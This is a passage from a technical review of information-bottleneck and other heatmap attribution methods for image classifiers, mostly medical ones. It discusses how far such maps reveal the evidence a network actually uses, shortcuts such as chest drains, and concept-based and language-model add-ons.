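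The target can be the probability of a class, the embedding of the whole image, or the features of all the separate patches. Averages over ten ImageNet photographs with ViT-S/16, a small vision transformer, were as follows:

| Preserved output | Mask budget | Match with the original, blurred surroundings | What the mask locates |
|---|---|---|---|
| class probability | 1.7% | class probability of 0.93 | pixels that suffice for one class |
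| image embedding | 8.6% | cosine similarity of 0.92 | pixels that suffice for the network's summary of the image |
| patch features | 6.3% | cosine similarity of 0.69 | pixels that suffice for local detail |

The budgets are hard to compare, because errors in a probability and in an embedding have different scales but the budget is given the same weight in both cases. The patch features also match the original much less closely. Still, the masks for the embedding are compact and cover whole objects, while those for patch features spread across the object.

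A photograph of an ice-cream sundae shows the change most clearly. ViT-S/16 gives "ice cream" a probability of 0.47 and "chocolate sauce" 0.44. The mask for "ice cream" has a budget of 1.6% and concentrates on the white scoop at the bottom of the glass. The mask for "chocolate sauce" has a budget of 1.4% and concentrates on the brown drizzle. With the embedding as the target, the budget rises to 10.5% and the mask covers both the scoop and the drizzle.

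The words in the two class maps come from ImageNet's list of classes. They identify which output the pixels support, but not whether the network uses the drizzle's colour, its shine or its thin streaks. The embedding map comes from comparing two lists of numbers, with no words at any stage. A person looking at the picture supplied the words "scoop" and "drizzle" in its description.

### What stays outside the mask

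The replacement for the hidden pixels affects the result as well. Trędowicz and colleagues fitted the masks with blurred surroundings, then measured the class probability again with plain grey ones:

| Photograph | Blurred surroundings | Grey surroundings |
|---|---|---|
| spaniel | 0.93 | 0.34 |
| coucal (a bird) | 1.00 | 0.26 |
| carousel | 0.97 | 0.97 |

The pixels inside the mask are enough by themselves for the carousel but not for the coucal, where the blurred remainder must have helped. Blurring removes fine detail but keeps colours and the rough layout, so the network probably needs some of those too. Part of the fall could also come from the grey area looking unfamiliar. Even so, the comparison gives more information than the mask about which kind of evidence matters, and it required changing the image.

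The same decision can also rest on different pixels. For the class target, masks from ViT-S/16 and from ConvNeXt-Tiny, a convolutional network of similar size, had an average IoU of 0.13. Repeated searches on the same network agreed at about 0.6, so random variation can't explain the low overlap between the two networks. Trędowicz and colleagues conclude that the two architectures rely on different evidence.

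Another of their experiments makes this less certain. They kept the top 10% of pixels, filled in the rest by interpolation and measured the class probability on 100 photographs. ViT-S/16 reached 58.8% with its own masks and 60.3% with the masks made for ConvNeXt-Tiny. Evenly scattered random pixels gave 51.6%, which is high because they make interpolation easy. If one network's mask works just as well for the other, low overlap may only mean that a photograph contains several sufficient sets of pixels. Either way, masks that cover largely different places have the same class name.

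### Who recognises the evidence

Viewers of a map without words must use their own knowledge to name what a bright area contains. They can usually do this easily, which is the most practical defence of such maps. A bird expert may recognise a beak, and a doctor a lesion. But the network may have used a different property of the same pixels.

SEAMS is a good test of this defence because Trędowicz and colleagues describe its masks on medical images as "clinically meaningful". They applied it to a network for retinopathy of prematurity, a disease in which blood vessels grow abnormally in the retinas of premature babies. The private dataset contains 18,690 photographs of 243 patients from a hospital in Kraków. According to the paper, the masks emphasise the course, twisting and width of the vessels, and mark the boundary between the parts of the retina with and without vessels, or the ridge that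 can form there.

Doctors do look at a vessel's course, twisting and width, but a mask that covers the vessel doesn't show which of these the network uses. The network might use only the contrast between the vessel and its surroundings. Because vessels are thin, blurring destroys them, so the search could keep them for any target that depends on fine detail. Straightening the vessels without changing their width would be a better test of whether the network uses twisting.

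The claim of clinical meaning is based on looking at example masks. The numerical evidence comes from a deletion test that removes the least important pixels first, so a higher score is better. SEAMS scored 65.89 and SmoothGrad 62.79. The difference was not statistically significant, though SEAMS did significantly better than four other gradient methods. Trędowicz and colleagues say that such tests do not establish whether the highlighted regions are clinically meaningful, and that this takes expert assessment. They ran a weight randomisation check only on ImageNet, where masks from trained and random networks had an IoU of 0.04. That result is evidence against SEAMS being just an edge detector, but it doesn't show which property of a vessel the retinal network uses.

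Expert outlines would make the assessment more objective, but an outline only shows where a lesion is. *Artificial intelligence-assisted endoscopic diagnosis of esophageal squamous cell carcinoma*, a review of AI for detecting a cancer of the gullet, warns that heatmaps can persuade people without being faithful to the model. It recommends checking them against expert annotations of lesions and their margins, and testing whether they stay stable when the image changes slightly. The signs it lists include brownish areas, irregular small vessels and a flat, depressed surface. One lesion can have all of these, so a heatmap that matches its outline perfectly still doesn't show which of them the model detected.

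### How much information and what kind

Wen and colleagues draw a distinction that seems to promise more. They write that mutual information and the bottleneck measure "amounts, not kinds", and contrast them with partial information decomposition, which sorts the information that two sources X₁ and X₂ carry about a target Y into four parts:

I(X₁,X₂;Y) = R + U₁ + U₂ + S

I(X₁;Y) = R + U₁

I(X₂;Y) = R + U₂

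Redundant information R is available from either source. Unique information, U₁ or U₂, is available from only one. Synergistic information S is available only from both together.

Two pixels are enough to show the difference. If both always have the same colour and Y is that colour, then R is 1 bit and the other parts are zero. If the pixels are independent and Y records whether their colours differ, neither pixel alone helps to predict Y, but both together determine it, so S is 1 bit. The total is 1 bit in both cases, so a bottleneck that measures only the total would not distinguish them, even though deleting one pixel leaves Y predictable in the first case and makes it unpredictable in the second.

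The three equations contain four unknowns, so the decomposition also needs a definition of redundancy, and Wen and colleagues note that existing definitions can give different results. For example, let Y be the pair of colours of two independent pixels. Each pixel provides a different bit, so one would expect U₁ and U₂ to be 1 bit each, as they are under a definition by Bertschinger and co-authors. The original definition, by Williams and Beer, compares only how much each pixel reduces the uncertainty about each outcome. These amounts are equal, so it gives 1 bit of redundancy and 1 bit of synergy.

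"Kind" here describes how the sources share the information, not what the information is about, so a redundant bit could be about a dog's ear or a patch of grass. Swapping black and white in one pixel changes neither the mutual information nor any of the four parts.

In the traffic-sign example, let the sources be colour and shape, and let Y be a network's prediction. Colour and shape always go together in the training images, so R is 1 bit for both networks and the decomposition cannot distinguish them. If all four combinations are equally common, colour provides 1 bit of unique information about the colour network's prediction, and shape provides 1 bit about the shape network's. The decomposition can then distinguish the networks, which is an advantage over the map. But the names come from a person, who first had to define "colour" and "shape" as variables and find signs on which they vary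 separately.

Wen and colleagues point out that a decomposition of observed data may count a shortcut in the dataset as unique information. For example, a watermark that appears mostly on photographs of dogs could count as a unique source of information about the label "dog". Finding out whether a classifier depends on the watermark would mean adding or removing it and running the classifier again.

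## What bottleneck maps show on medical images without anatomical information

A doctor reading a heatmap on an X-ray wants to know which organ is involved, on which side of the body, and often how large the finding is. The objective of a visual bottleneck includes none of this. Between 2021 and 2023, researchers applied IBA and its variants to chest X-rays, CT scans and blood cells, using networks that are now old. In all three cases, the anatomical reading came from a segmentation, an expert's markings or the researchers themselves.

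### Chest X-rays

Khakzar and colleagues did the most detailed of these studies in the 2021 paper that introduced Inverse IBA. They used DenseNet-121, a convolutional network with four blocks of layers, and placed the bottleneck after the third block. Their X-rays came from two datasets. NIH ChestX-ray8 has labels for eight conditions and boxes that experts drew around the findings. In BrixIA, each of six lung regions has a severity grade from 0 to 3, so the total ranges from 0 to 18.

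Ordinary IBA stops at a sufficient part of the evidence, so Inverse IBA looks for all of it. A second variant, Multi-layer IBA, is designed to produce finer maps. Khakzar and colleagues ran IBA after each of the first three blocks, applied a threshold to each map and kept only the pixels that passed in all three. The early maps supply detail, and the deeper ones filter out the extra areas that the early maps highlight.

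The third variant, Regression IBA, explains networks that output a number instead of a class. Its fit term can be the squared error (f(Z) − y)², where f(Z) is the network's output with noise and y is the correct total. For a patient with a low total, this term favours regions that keep the output low, so healthy lung appears bright. One alternative term favours regions that raise the output, and another keeps the output with noise close to the output without it.

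Khakzar and colleagues applied Regression IBA to a network trained only on the total scores. The correlation between a pixel's attribution and the grade of its lung region was 0.48 and 0.44 for two versions of the fit term, compared with 0.0004 for random maps. The network had therefore learned something about where the disease was severe, although the totals contain no locations. A separate segmentation network outlined the lungs, and Khakzar and colleagues divided each lung into three, so the six regions did not come from the bottleneck.

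They also measured the overlap (IoU) with the expert boxes on NIH ChestX-ray8 and with the graded regions on BrixIA:

| Data | Grad-CAM | Integrated Gradients | IBA | Inverse IBA | Multi-layer IBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH, all conditions | 0.077 | 0.076 | 0.114 | 0.088 | 0.189 |
| BrixIA, grade 0 or 1 | 0.110 | 0.176 | 0.145 | 0.194 | 0.171 |
| BrixIA, grade 2 | 0.000 | 0.130 | 0.130 | 0.245 | 0.257 |
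| BrixIA, grade 3 | 0.011 | 0.140 | 0.222 | 0.243 | 0.257 |

A bottleneck variant did best in every row, but the highest overlap was only about a quarter. On the NIH images, ordinary IBA only tied with plain gradients, at 0.114.

The maps were more useful for comparing two networks. Khakzar and colleagues trained one NIH classifier in the usual way and another with extra weight on positive labels, which are rare. The two networks had almost the same AUROC (0.790 and 0.788), but the Inverse IBA maps had an average overlap with the boxes of 0.024 for the first and 0.065 for the second. Khakzar and colleagues conclude that the second network's features are more relevant to the diseases, a difference that the AUROC did not reveal. Both overlaps are still very small. For a collapsed lung, they were 0.003 and 0.016, so the highlighted areas had almost nothing in common with the boxes, and the score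 doesn't show what the networks used instead.

### CT scans and blood cells

*Information Bottleneck Attribution for Visual Explanations of Diagnosis and Prognosis*, by Demir and colleagues, compares IBA with Grad-CAM on MosMedData, a collection of 1,110 lung CT studies from Moscow hospitals. A ResNeSt network classified CT slices as healthy or as showing Covid-19 with 73.87% accuracy. About 77% of the studies show Covid-19, so labelling everyone as ill would have been more accurate, though it would have missed all the healthy people, 71% of whom ResNeSt recognised.

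Four physicians compared the two methods on 30 scans that the researchers had selected as representative. They preferred IBA by a wide margin and judged that most of its maps located the disease satisfactorily. Their ratings are good evidence that the maps match visible lesions, but the comparison did not test whether the network relied on those lesions.

A lung segmentation also removed everything outside the lungs from both methods' maps, so the bright areas lay in the lungs because of the segmentation, not the bottleneck. If the network had relied on the edge of the scanner table, the maps could not have shown it.

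Demir and colleagues also wanted to estimate severity, which MosMedData defines by how much of the lung looks hazy, with up to 25% being mild and 50–75% severe. IBA is poorly suited to this. Suppose 60% of a patient's lung is hazy, but an area covering 10% is enough for the network to detect Covid-19. A perfect IBA map could then cover only 10% of the lung, and a severe case would look mild. Demir and colleagues claim more stable severity estimates than similar methods, but they don't compare the maps with the severity classes numerically.

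*Pixel-Level Explanation of Multiple Instance Learning Models in Biomedical Single Cell Images* (Sadafi, Adonkina and colleagues, 2023) examines a network that identifies subtypes of acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer, from many images of single white blood cells. The network gives each of a patient's cells a weight and combines them into one diagnosis. The weights show which cells mattered, and the researchers adapted IBA, InputIBA, Grad-CAM and LRP to show which pixels mattered within a cell.

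No method was best throughout. On the smaller dataset, with 106 patients, Grad-CAM did best on ROAR and on insertion and deletion. On the larger one, with 81,214 cells, removing the pixels that IBA highlighted led to a clear drop in accuracy in ROAR, while InputIBA and LRP did best on insertion and deletion. The paper lists LRP among the best methods on ROAR for the larger dataset in one place, but calls it similar to random in another. On the smaller dataset, the classifier's accuracy was 65%, below the 68% it would have reached by always choosing the more common subtype.

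A medical expert marked the relevant structures in a few cells. All four methods agreed with the expert in the first two examples shown, but only sometimes in the others. Sadafi and colleagues describe the areas that IBA highlighted as abnormal cytoplasm, structures in the nucleus and granules. They supplied these names from their own knowledge of blood cells. On the smaller dataset, IBA also highlighted red blood cells around the white blood cell. The red blood cells might contain real evidence, such as a difference in how the slides were stained, or the highlighting might be a flaw in the map.

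### Which structure, and on which side

A chest X-ray flattens the full depth of the chest into one picture, whereas cells on a slide lie mostly side by side. Each pixel records how much of the beam got through everything in its path, which may include skin, a rib, lung and part of the heart. If a rib absorbs 3 units, the lung behind it 1 and a small tumour 2, the total is 6. A thicker rib that absorbs 5 units in front of a healthy lung that absorbs 1 gives the same total. A radiologist can often tell the two cases apart by the surrounding shapes, and a network might too. But a score of 3 bits at that position would not show whether the network had responded to the rib or the tumour.

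This ambiguity affects important cases, since most of the lung cancers that radiologists miss on X-rays are behind dense structures such as ribs, according to *Separation of target anatomical structure and occlusions in chest radiographs* (2020).

Organ outlines help identify the structure at a bright pixel in a bottleneck map, but they don't always narrow it to one. *RadGenome-Anatomy* (Ye, Meng and colleagues, 2026) provides outlines of 210 structures for 25,692 X-ray studies. It defines each structure in three dimensions, where the structures are separate, and then projects it onto the plane of the X-ray. Several outlines can therefore cover the same pixel, so a bright pixel there could correspond to any of those structures.

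To name the side of the body, a reader must also know that nobody has mirrored the image, because the patient's left lung appears on the right of a standard chest X-ray. Many training programs mirror images to get more variety. *A Deep Convolutional Neural Network for COVID-19 Detection Using Chest X-Rays* (2020) did so with a probability of 50%, following CheXNet, an influential earlier network. *COVID-19 Classification of X-ray Images Using Deep Neural Networks* (2020) gives two reasons for the practice: Covid-19 affects the lungs symmetrically, and the labels do not always record the direction from which the X-ray was taken.

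Training with mirrored images encourages a network to give the same answer for an image and its mirror image. If it succeeds completely, mirroring the input only mirrors the heatmap, and neither the class nor the score in bits shows that left and right were swapped. The heart usually shows which side is which because it points to the patient's left, but in people with dextrocardia it points to the right. *Checklist for responsible deep learning modeling of medical images* (2020) lists dextrocardia and diseases of particular lung lobes as reasons to be careful with mirroring.

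Adding text does not necessarily solve the problem. *Your other Left!* (2025) tested four models that combine images and language, including GPT-4o, on the relative positions of structures in medical images, and all four failed. Their answers seemed to depend more on where organs normally are than on the image, which can lead to errors when a patient's anatomy is unusual. Newer models may do better.

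### An enlarged heart is a ratio

Doctors judge the size of a heart by comparing its width with the width of the chest. *Automated Cardiothoracic Ratio Calculation and Cardiomegaly Detection using Deep Learning Approach* (2020) gives the formula for the cardiothoracic ratio:

CTR = (MRD + MLD) / ID

MRD and MLD are the greatest distances from the body's midline to the right and left edges of the heart, and ID is the inner width of the chest. The usual upper limit for a normal heart is 0.5.

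*CXReasonAgent* (2026), a system that answers questions about chest X-rays and shows its measurements, includes an example with a heart 1,320 pixels wide in a chest 2,400 pixels wide, a ratio of 0.55. The system's threshold for an enlarged heart is 0.50 if the beam enters from the back and 0.55 if it enters from the front, so this heart counts as enlarged either way. In a chest 2,800 pixels wide, the same heart would have a ratio of 0.47 and count as normal.

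Radiologists can judge whether a heart is enlarged from the ratio of its width to the chest's, but a heatmap only scores individual locations. In Khakzar and colleagues' examples of enlarged hearts, the maps highlighted the whole heart region, both of its sides or only its corners, depending on the variant of IBA and the image. The corners might mark the ends of the width a radiologist would measure, but a network that responded only to the heart's absolute size could produce the same map. Even if the chest wall were bright too, the map would not show whether the network had compared the two widths. A better test would be to widen the chest in the image and leave the heart unchanged. If the network uses the ratio, its predicted probability of an enlarged heart should fall.

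### Findings that consist of something missing

In diabetic eye disease, doctors look for areas of the retina where the smallest blood vessels have disappeared. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026) write in *What is Missing?* that standard attribution methods can miss such evidence because these methods highlight only what is present. They say a neuron encodes the absence of a concept if adding the concept to the image lowers the neuron's activation.

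In one experiment, Hesse and colleagues used photographs of skin lesions. In the training set, every benign lesion had a coloured patch beside it and no malignant lesion did. An ordinary network learned to rely on the patch. They then trained another network with a penalty for attribution on the patches, which reduced the share of attribution there from 0.40 to 0.08.

However, this network recognised 88% of malignant lesions without a patch and only 17% of those with one. It seemed to have mostly stopped using the patch as evidence for "benign", but it still used a missing patch as evidence for "malignant". An ordinary map of a malignant lesion could not show this because the photograph contained no patch to highlight. Hesse and colleagues found the effect by computing the attribution for "malignant" on benign photographs, where the patch had a negative score. When they also penalised this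 attribution, recognition of malignant lesions with a patch rose from 17% to 43%, still only about half of 88%.

IBA can register some absences because it measures how far a feature is from its usual value. Suppose a feature that responds to blood vessels is two standard deviations below its mean at one point in the retina (r = −2). IBA's score depends on r², so at the same mask value the score is the same as for r = 2. The search may also need to keep this feature, because replacing it with noise centred on the mean would partly restore the missing vessels. An area can therefore be bright because it has no vessels or because it has too many, and the map does not show which.

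The coloured patch is harder because it can appear in different places. At any one location, most photographs have no patch, so when it is absent the features there hardly differ from their means.

A vessel segmentation can separate missing vessels from abnormal ones. In *Interpretable Retinal Disease Prediction Using Biology-Informed Heterogeneous Graph Representations* (2025), 82.3% of the experts' markings of abnormal vessels overlapped with the segmented vessels, while 91.7% of the marked areas without blood flow lay outside them. The researchers therefore restricted heatmaps to the vessels when looking for abnormal vessels, and to the gaps between them when looking for areas without blood flow. This improved agreement with the experts on a test set of 11 eyes without changing the networks, so the improvement came entirely from the segmentation.

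### A collapsed lung and its drain

When a lung collapses, air collects between it and the chest wall, and doctors often insert a drain there to treat it. The disease and its treatment then appear in nearly the same place on the X-ray. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examined a DenseNet-121 trained to detect collapsed lungs and 13 other conditions. A radiologist reviewing its errors noticed that many of the collapsed lungs it missed had no drain. Its AUROC was 0.94 for collapsed lungs with drains and 0.77 for those without.

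The overall figure of 0.87 hid this difference because 80% of the collapsed lungs in the test set had a drain. A network that relies on drains is least reliable for untreated patients, who are in the most danger. *Exploring large scale public medical image datasets* (2019), an earlier paper by Oakden-Rayner, reports that many of the lungs with drains no longer looked collapsed, probably because the treatment had worked. In those images, the drain was the main sign left for the network to learn.

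Mislabelled images may explain part of the gap. The earlier paper found that only 60% of the images labelled as showing a collapsed lung without a drain really showed a collapsed lung, so some of the network's apparent misses could have been correct. But *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026) cites a later study that found the same pattern in a second dataset, CheXpert.

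A bottleneck map would have difficulty separating a chest drain from the collapsed lung it treats. For an image of 224 × 224 pixels, the third block of DenseNet-121 outputs a 14 × 14 grid. If the X-ray is 40 cm wide, each grid position covers nearly 3 cm, enough to include the drain, the edge of the lung and the air beside it. A bright position could reflect any of them. A map of the drain could also overlap well with a doctor's box around the collapsed lung, so a high overlap score would not rule out that the model relied on the drain.

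The same doubt applies to other findings that stand out. Clark and colleagues point out that brain lesions on MRI scans and cancer cells in tissue samples often contrast with their surroundings. A method that tends to highlight conspicuous areas would match the experts' outlines on such images even if the network had used something else. They warn that artificial lesions inserted to test heatmaps could inflate the results for the same reason.

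Separating patients with and without drains gives a clearer answer, but someone first has to label the drains. *Pneumothorax detection in chest radiographs* did this for 3,062 X-rays of patients lying down, 760 of whom had a collapsed lung. Established networks had an AUROC of at most 0.778, and in some subgroups the drains left them unable to detect a collapsed lung. A network whose training included outlines of the detached membrane around the lung reached 0.877 and depended much less on drains. Its architecture and training images also differed, so the outlines may not account for the whole gain.

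Some shortcuts have no particular location. *Look What the Probes Dragged In!* gives the example of uniform noise across the whole image. If a network relied on such noise, an accurate heatmap could be bright everywhere, and a reader might mistake it for a failed map.

### Why compression can remove anatomy

Every chest X-ray shows ribs, collarbones, a spine and a heart. A feature that only indicates the presence of a heart has the same value for almost every patient, so it carries practically no information about the diagnosis, and a bottleneck should remove it. But radiologists use these structures as landmarks, for example by counting ribs to describe how high a shadow lies. The best compressed representation for deciding whether a patient is ill may therefore lack the landmarks needed to describe where the illness is.

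Some researchers explicitly aim to remove anatomy. In *Information Bottleneck-based Causal Attention for Multi-label Medical Image Recognition* (MICCAI 2025), Cui, Li and colleagues count "background and inherent anatomical structures" among the features irrelevant to the class. Their method, IBCA, trains a vision transformer with a separate attention map for each disease and a KL penalty that limits unnecessary information in the maps. *Multi-scale information bottleneck with confidence-weighted decision fusion* takes a similar approach to breast ultrasound, suppressing glandular tissue texture along with image noise and differences between devices.

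Cui and colleagues tested IBCA on 2,208 photographs of the retina with 20 possible labels and 3,865 colonoscopy images with four types of lesion. The table shows mean average precision, which measures how well a network ranks images with a condition above those without it:

| Version | Retina | Colonoscopy |
|---|---|---|
| best competing method | 68.41 | 74.96 |
| IBCA without its three main components | 72.81 | 75.34 |
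| complete IBCA | 73.43 | 76.38 |

IBCA came first on both, but it kept most of its lead on the retinal images when Cui and colleagues removed the bottleneck and the other two components. Together, the three components added only 0.62 and 1.04 points on this measure. They had a larger effect on recall, the share of true findings detected, raising its average over the retinal labels from 59.26% to 66.74%. Treating anatomy as redundant seems to help classification somewhat. The evidence for better explanations consists of example maps, which Cui and colleagues judged by how well the maps covered the lesions.

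The principle allows a bottleneck to keep anatomy that helps the prediction. Suppose hearts and chests are each either narrow or wide, all four combinations are equally common, and the label is "enlarged" only for a wide heart in a narrow chest. The heart's width alone provides 0.31 bits about the label, and so does the chest's width, but together they provide 0.81 bits. A good bottleneck therefore keeps both widths if the penalty is low enough. Although every patient has a chest, its width is informative because it varies between patients. If all the chests in the dataset had the same width, the bottleneck would drop it.

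In a single IBA map, the chest wall may be dark even if the network uses its width. If a patient's chest is of average width, its features are close to their means, and the noise that replaces them is centred on the same values. Replacing them may then hardly change the prediction, so the search can remove them to reduce the penalty. The map would highlight only the heart, although the diagnosis depends on both.

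Doctors usually see the heatmap on top of the X-ray, where they can still use the ribs and chest wall as landmarks. The missing anatomical information matters more when a program has to turn the map into a written finding, or when later processing uses only the compressed features.

### Heatmaps from medical vision-language models

Medical vision-language models answer questions about an image in words, so they can name a finding and a body part. In *Attention Without Grounding*, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) examined whether heatmaps from these models point to the evidence behind the answers. They tested three versions of MedGemma-4B, LLaVA-RAD, and Qwen3-VL-8B. All have between 4 and 8 billion parameters, so the results may not apply to much larger models.

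The first test used 637 X-rays from the PadChest collection, with boxes drawn by radiologists. For the original MedGemma, the correct boxes had an attention score of 0.037. Boxes moved elsewhere scored higher, between 0.042 and 0.052 depending on how the researchers chose the new position and size. Attention was therefore no better at locating the correct boxes than at locating arbitrary parts of the X-ray.

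The second test used 643 samples from CheXlocalize, in which radiologists had outlined the findings pixel by pixel. No method put more than 22% of its total score inside the outlines for any of the vision-language models. Findings often cover only a small part of an X-ray, which makes a high percentage hard to reach. Attention rollout, which did no better than chance here, put 7.3% inside, so the best maps did about three times as well.

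For comparison, Sadanandan and Behzadan used Grad-CAM to explain two ordinary X-ray classifiers. The share inside the outlines was only about 21% for one of them, so the 22% limit does not separate classifiers from vision-language models. They judge the classifiers favourably because both classifiers' maps clearly beat shuffled maps on every measure. But some MedGemma maps also beat shuffled ones. For the most extensively fine-tuned version, the difference was significant on at least one measure for eight of the ten conditions.

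The third test gives stronger evidence against the heatmaps because it changes the image. Sadanandan and Behzadan divided each PadChest image into a 16 × 16 grid, covered one square at a time and recorded how much the model's preference for its answer fell. The correlation between a square's attention and this drop was slightly negative for all three versions of MedGemma (−0.050 to −0.168) and for Qwen3-VL (−0.117), whereas it should have been positive if attention showed what mattered. On another dataset, VinDr-CXR, the correlations for MedGemma were positive but close to zero, at about 0.06.

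LLaVA-RAD's attention map had a slight positive correlation (0.137) with effects that were close to zero. The model gave the same answer without the image 99.1% of the time.

A poor heatmap does not prove that a model ignores the relevant anatomy. Sadanandan and Behzadan also tested CheXagent, a model specialised in chest X-rays, by covering either the radiologist's box or a random area of the same size. On VinDr-CXR, covering the box had a much larger effect than covering a random area, so the model's decision depended on the marked area. On PadChest, there was no clear difference.

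None of the six methods in the study was an information bottleneck. Three use attention, two use gradients or related class-activation maps, and the sixth, RISE, hides random parts of the image. The test with outlines covered only four of them. We therefore cannot assume that the 22% limit holds for bottlenecks. It is also not comparable with M2IB's 22.59% on MS-CXR, which measures IoU instead of the share of the score inside an outline.

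A bottleneck might do better in the third test. Attention weights show how heavily a model weights each patch when it combines information, but its answer may not depend on the patches it weights most. A bottleneck replaces features with noise and checks whether the answer changes, which is closer to covering squares of the image. But if MedGemma uses areas outside the radiologists' outlines, an accurate bottleneck map should also fall outside them.

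If the question alone determines LLaVA-RAD's answer, the search can replace all the image features with noise without changing the answer, so the IBA score should be close to zero everywhere. This would correctly show that the answer hardly depends on the image.

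## Adding text, concepts or anatomy to the map

Heatmaps don't name what they highlight, so researchers have tried adding organ outlines, lists of clinical terms, boxes drawn by experts and other patient data. Some methods use this information only to label a finished map, so it cannot affect the network's decision. Others build it into the network or its training, where it might affect the decision, though this needs checking.

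### Laying organ outlines over a finished map

The simplest addition is an anatomical overlay. A segmentation network or an atlas, which is a standard body or brain with labelled parts, supplies an outline for each structure. A program then adds up the map's scores inside each outline and divides by the total. In this invented example, the map of a chest X-ray has a total score of 200 bits:

| Area | Score | Share of the score | Share without the background | Share of the image |
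|---|---|---|---|---|
| heart | 80 bits | 40% | 50% | 10% |
| left lung | 50 bits | 25% | 31% | 15% |
| right lung | 30 bits | 15% | 19% | 20% |
| outside all outlines | 40 bits | 20% | – | 55% |

A user can now state that 40% of the score lies inside the heart outline, which the map alone could not show. The last column is useful because a large structure collects more of the score by chance. The heart's score per unit area is four times the average, and the right lung's is below average. Leaving out the background raises the heart's share to 50% without changing the map. On a real X-ray, where outlines can overlap, the program must also either count the overlapping pixels twice or assign each one to a single structure.

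Most of the bits in a bottleneck map may be unrelated to the class, so finding 40% of the map's bits in the heart does not mean that the heart contributed 40% of the decision.

Nguezet, Fute and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging visual saliency and large language models for explainable deep learning*, have a language model write a report from such shares. They trained nine convolutional networks on MRI images of three types of brain tumour and explained the best one, which classified 460 of 483 test images correctly. Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM, produces a heatmap, and a threshold turns it into a mask. The Harvard–Oxford atlas of the brain's cortex supplies the names of the regions. They then give Grok 3, Mistral or LLaMA a file with the predicted tumour type, the regions and their percentages.

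Errors can arise before the language model generates any text. For each test image, Nguezet and colleagues tried thresholds between the 70th and 97th percentiles and kept the one whose mask best matched the true outline of the tumour. Even so, the average overlap (IoU) was only 0.259. A new patient has no such outline, so the masks would probably be worse.

The atlas step is also crude. The published procedure resizes an atlas slice to match the image, without fitting it to the shape of the patient's brain, and drops all unlabelled pixels. Pituitary tumours, the largest of the three classes, grow from a gland below the brain, which a cortical atlas does not label. For these patients, the percentages can describe only the part of the mask that overlaps the cortex.

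A sample report by Grok 3 concerns a patient whose predicted tumour was a meningioma, a usually benign growth on the membranes around the brain. It places 64.10% of the tumour in the front part of the cingulate gyrus and 32.46% in the insular cortex. These percentages describe the heatmap's bright area, not the tumour itself. The prompt had instructed the language model to treat the two as the same.

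The report also calls the prediction plausible because the highlighted regions lie near the brain's surface and membranes. The file's template has no entry for the surface or membranes, so Grok 3 probably drew this reason from general information about meningiomas. The report then discusses possible effects on emotion and decision-making, and several treatments. These additions may be medically sound, but they are not evidence from the classifier, which contributed only its output and the location of the heat.

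The evaluation could not distinguish the two because Nguezet and colleagues measured vocabulary variety, readability and how smoothly one sentence follows another. A fluent report about the wrong tumour could score well on all three. They acknowledge that radiologists have not yet assessed the reports. A simple check would be to change "meningioma" to "glioma" in the file and keep the regions the same. If the new report described the prediction as equally plausible, its reasons would depend on the label and not on the heatmap.

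### Making the decision depend on named concepts

Clinical terms placed inside the network should be able to affect its decision. *When Do Language-Grounded Explanations Help?* (Noor and Gutiérrez Gaitán, 2026) tests whether they do. The paper's network grades pain in photographs of sheep's faces using an established veterinary scale, which describes signs such as rotated ears and partly closed eyes.

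In the first version, the network computes features h for each eye, ear or nose and adds information u from the text:

z = h + γu

Here u is a weighted average of the embeddings of four descriptions that apply to that part of the face. The weights should show which description fits best. The learned gate γ lies between 0 and 1 and controls how much of the text gets through. It averaged 0.411, so the network seemed to be using the text, and the system could produce fluent explanations that named clinical signs.

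But removing a description changed the predicted class's score by only about 0.0001, when scores were on the order of 1 to 10. The most influential description matched the predicted pain level in only 28 of 86 regions. The weights were all close to 0.25, so u was nearly the same for every photograph. Adding this nearly constant u to the features did no harm, and h already contained enough information to grade the pain.

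Deleting one of four descriptions is a weak test by itself, because the other three might make up for the loss. But a network trained without any of the text did about as well, with a kappa of 0.595 compared with 0.578. (Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with 1 as perfect agreement.)

Noor and Gutiérrez Gaitán then removed the direct path from the image features to the decision. The second version is a concept bottleneck with eight scores, such as "ear rotated" and "eye partly closed", and its classifier reads nothing else. They trained it both with and without labels for the concepts:

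| Version | Agreement on pain (kappa) | Accuracy of the concepts |
|---|---|---|
| image features only | 0.609 | – |
| image features plus text | 0.578 | – |
| concept scores only, trained with concept labels | 0.524 | 0.801 |
| concept scores only, trained without concept labels | 0.528 | 0.109 |

Forcing the decision through the concepts reduced accuracy somewhat, though the differences in kappa are small compared with the variation between test folds. Without concept labels, the network graded pain just as well, but its concept scores were nearly always wrong. Changing the "ear rotated" score would still change the decision, since the classifier depends on it, but the score wouldn't detect rotated ears.

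The network's accuracy of 0.801 is below the 0.869 it would reach by always naming the most common state of each facial part, since most sheep in the dataset were not in pain. Its results on the rarer states are better evidence that it learned something. For example, it recognised 52.5% of the rotated ears, although only 9.1% of all ears were rotated.

An explanation can name the wrong feature, as happened with the nose. A tense nose in an "extended V" shape is a sign of severe pain, and it occurs once among the 1,941 labelled regions. In a sample of twelve test images, the network assigned this state to six of eleven noses. All six were relaxed, and the score counted as evidence that the sheep was not in pain. The network had apparently found some other feature that is common in healthy sheep, and the explanation reported it as a tense nose.

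The location attached to a concept can also be misleading. This network shares information between facial parts before it computes the concept scores, so the score for an eye also reflects the rest of the face. Without this sharing, concept accuracy rose to 0.911, but kappa fell to 0.446.

In *Beyond Explanation*, Thapa, Quest and colleagues (2026) add concepts to existing networks. They freeze a medical image encoder and learn a linear map from its features to the embedding space of BioMedCLIP, a CLIP-style model trained on medical images and text. They use the mapped features to compute scores for named concepts, 34 for ovarian ultrasound and 10 for chest X-rays, and a new classifier makes the diagnosis from those scores.

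When a prediction is wrong, an algorithm searches for the concepts that caused the error. It ranks concepts by how strongly a small change in each would affect the score of the correct class. It tries setting the top concept's score to 0 and to 1, then tries all four combinations for the top two, and keeps adding concepts until the prediction becomes correct. A doctor might learn that the classifier would have called a mass benign if the score for "ascites" (fluid in the abdomen) had been 0, and can then judge whether ascites should matter in this case. The corrected sets of scores also serve as extra training examples for the new classifier.

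This retraining raised accuracy on chest X-rays from 57% to 59%. On ultrasound images that differed from the training data, accuracy rose from 74.0% to 75.3%, or about 8 more correct images out of 644. It stayed at 85% on the ordinary ultrasound test set.

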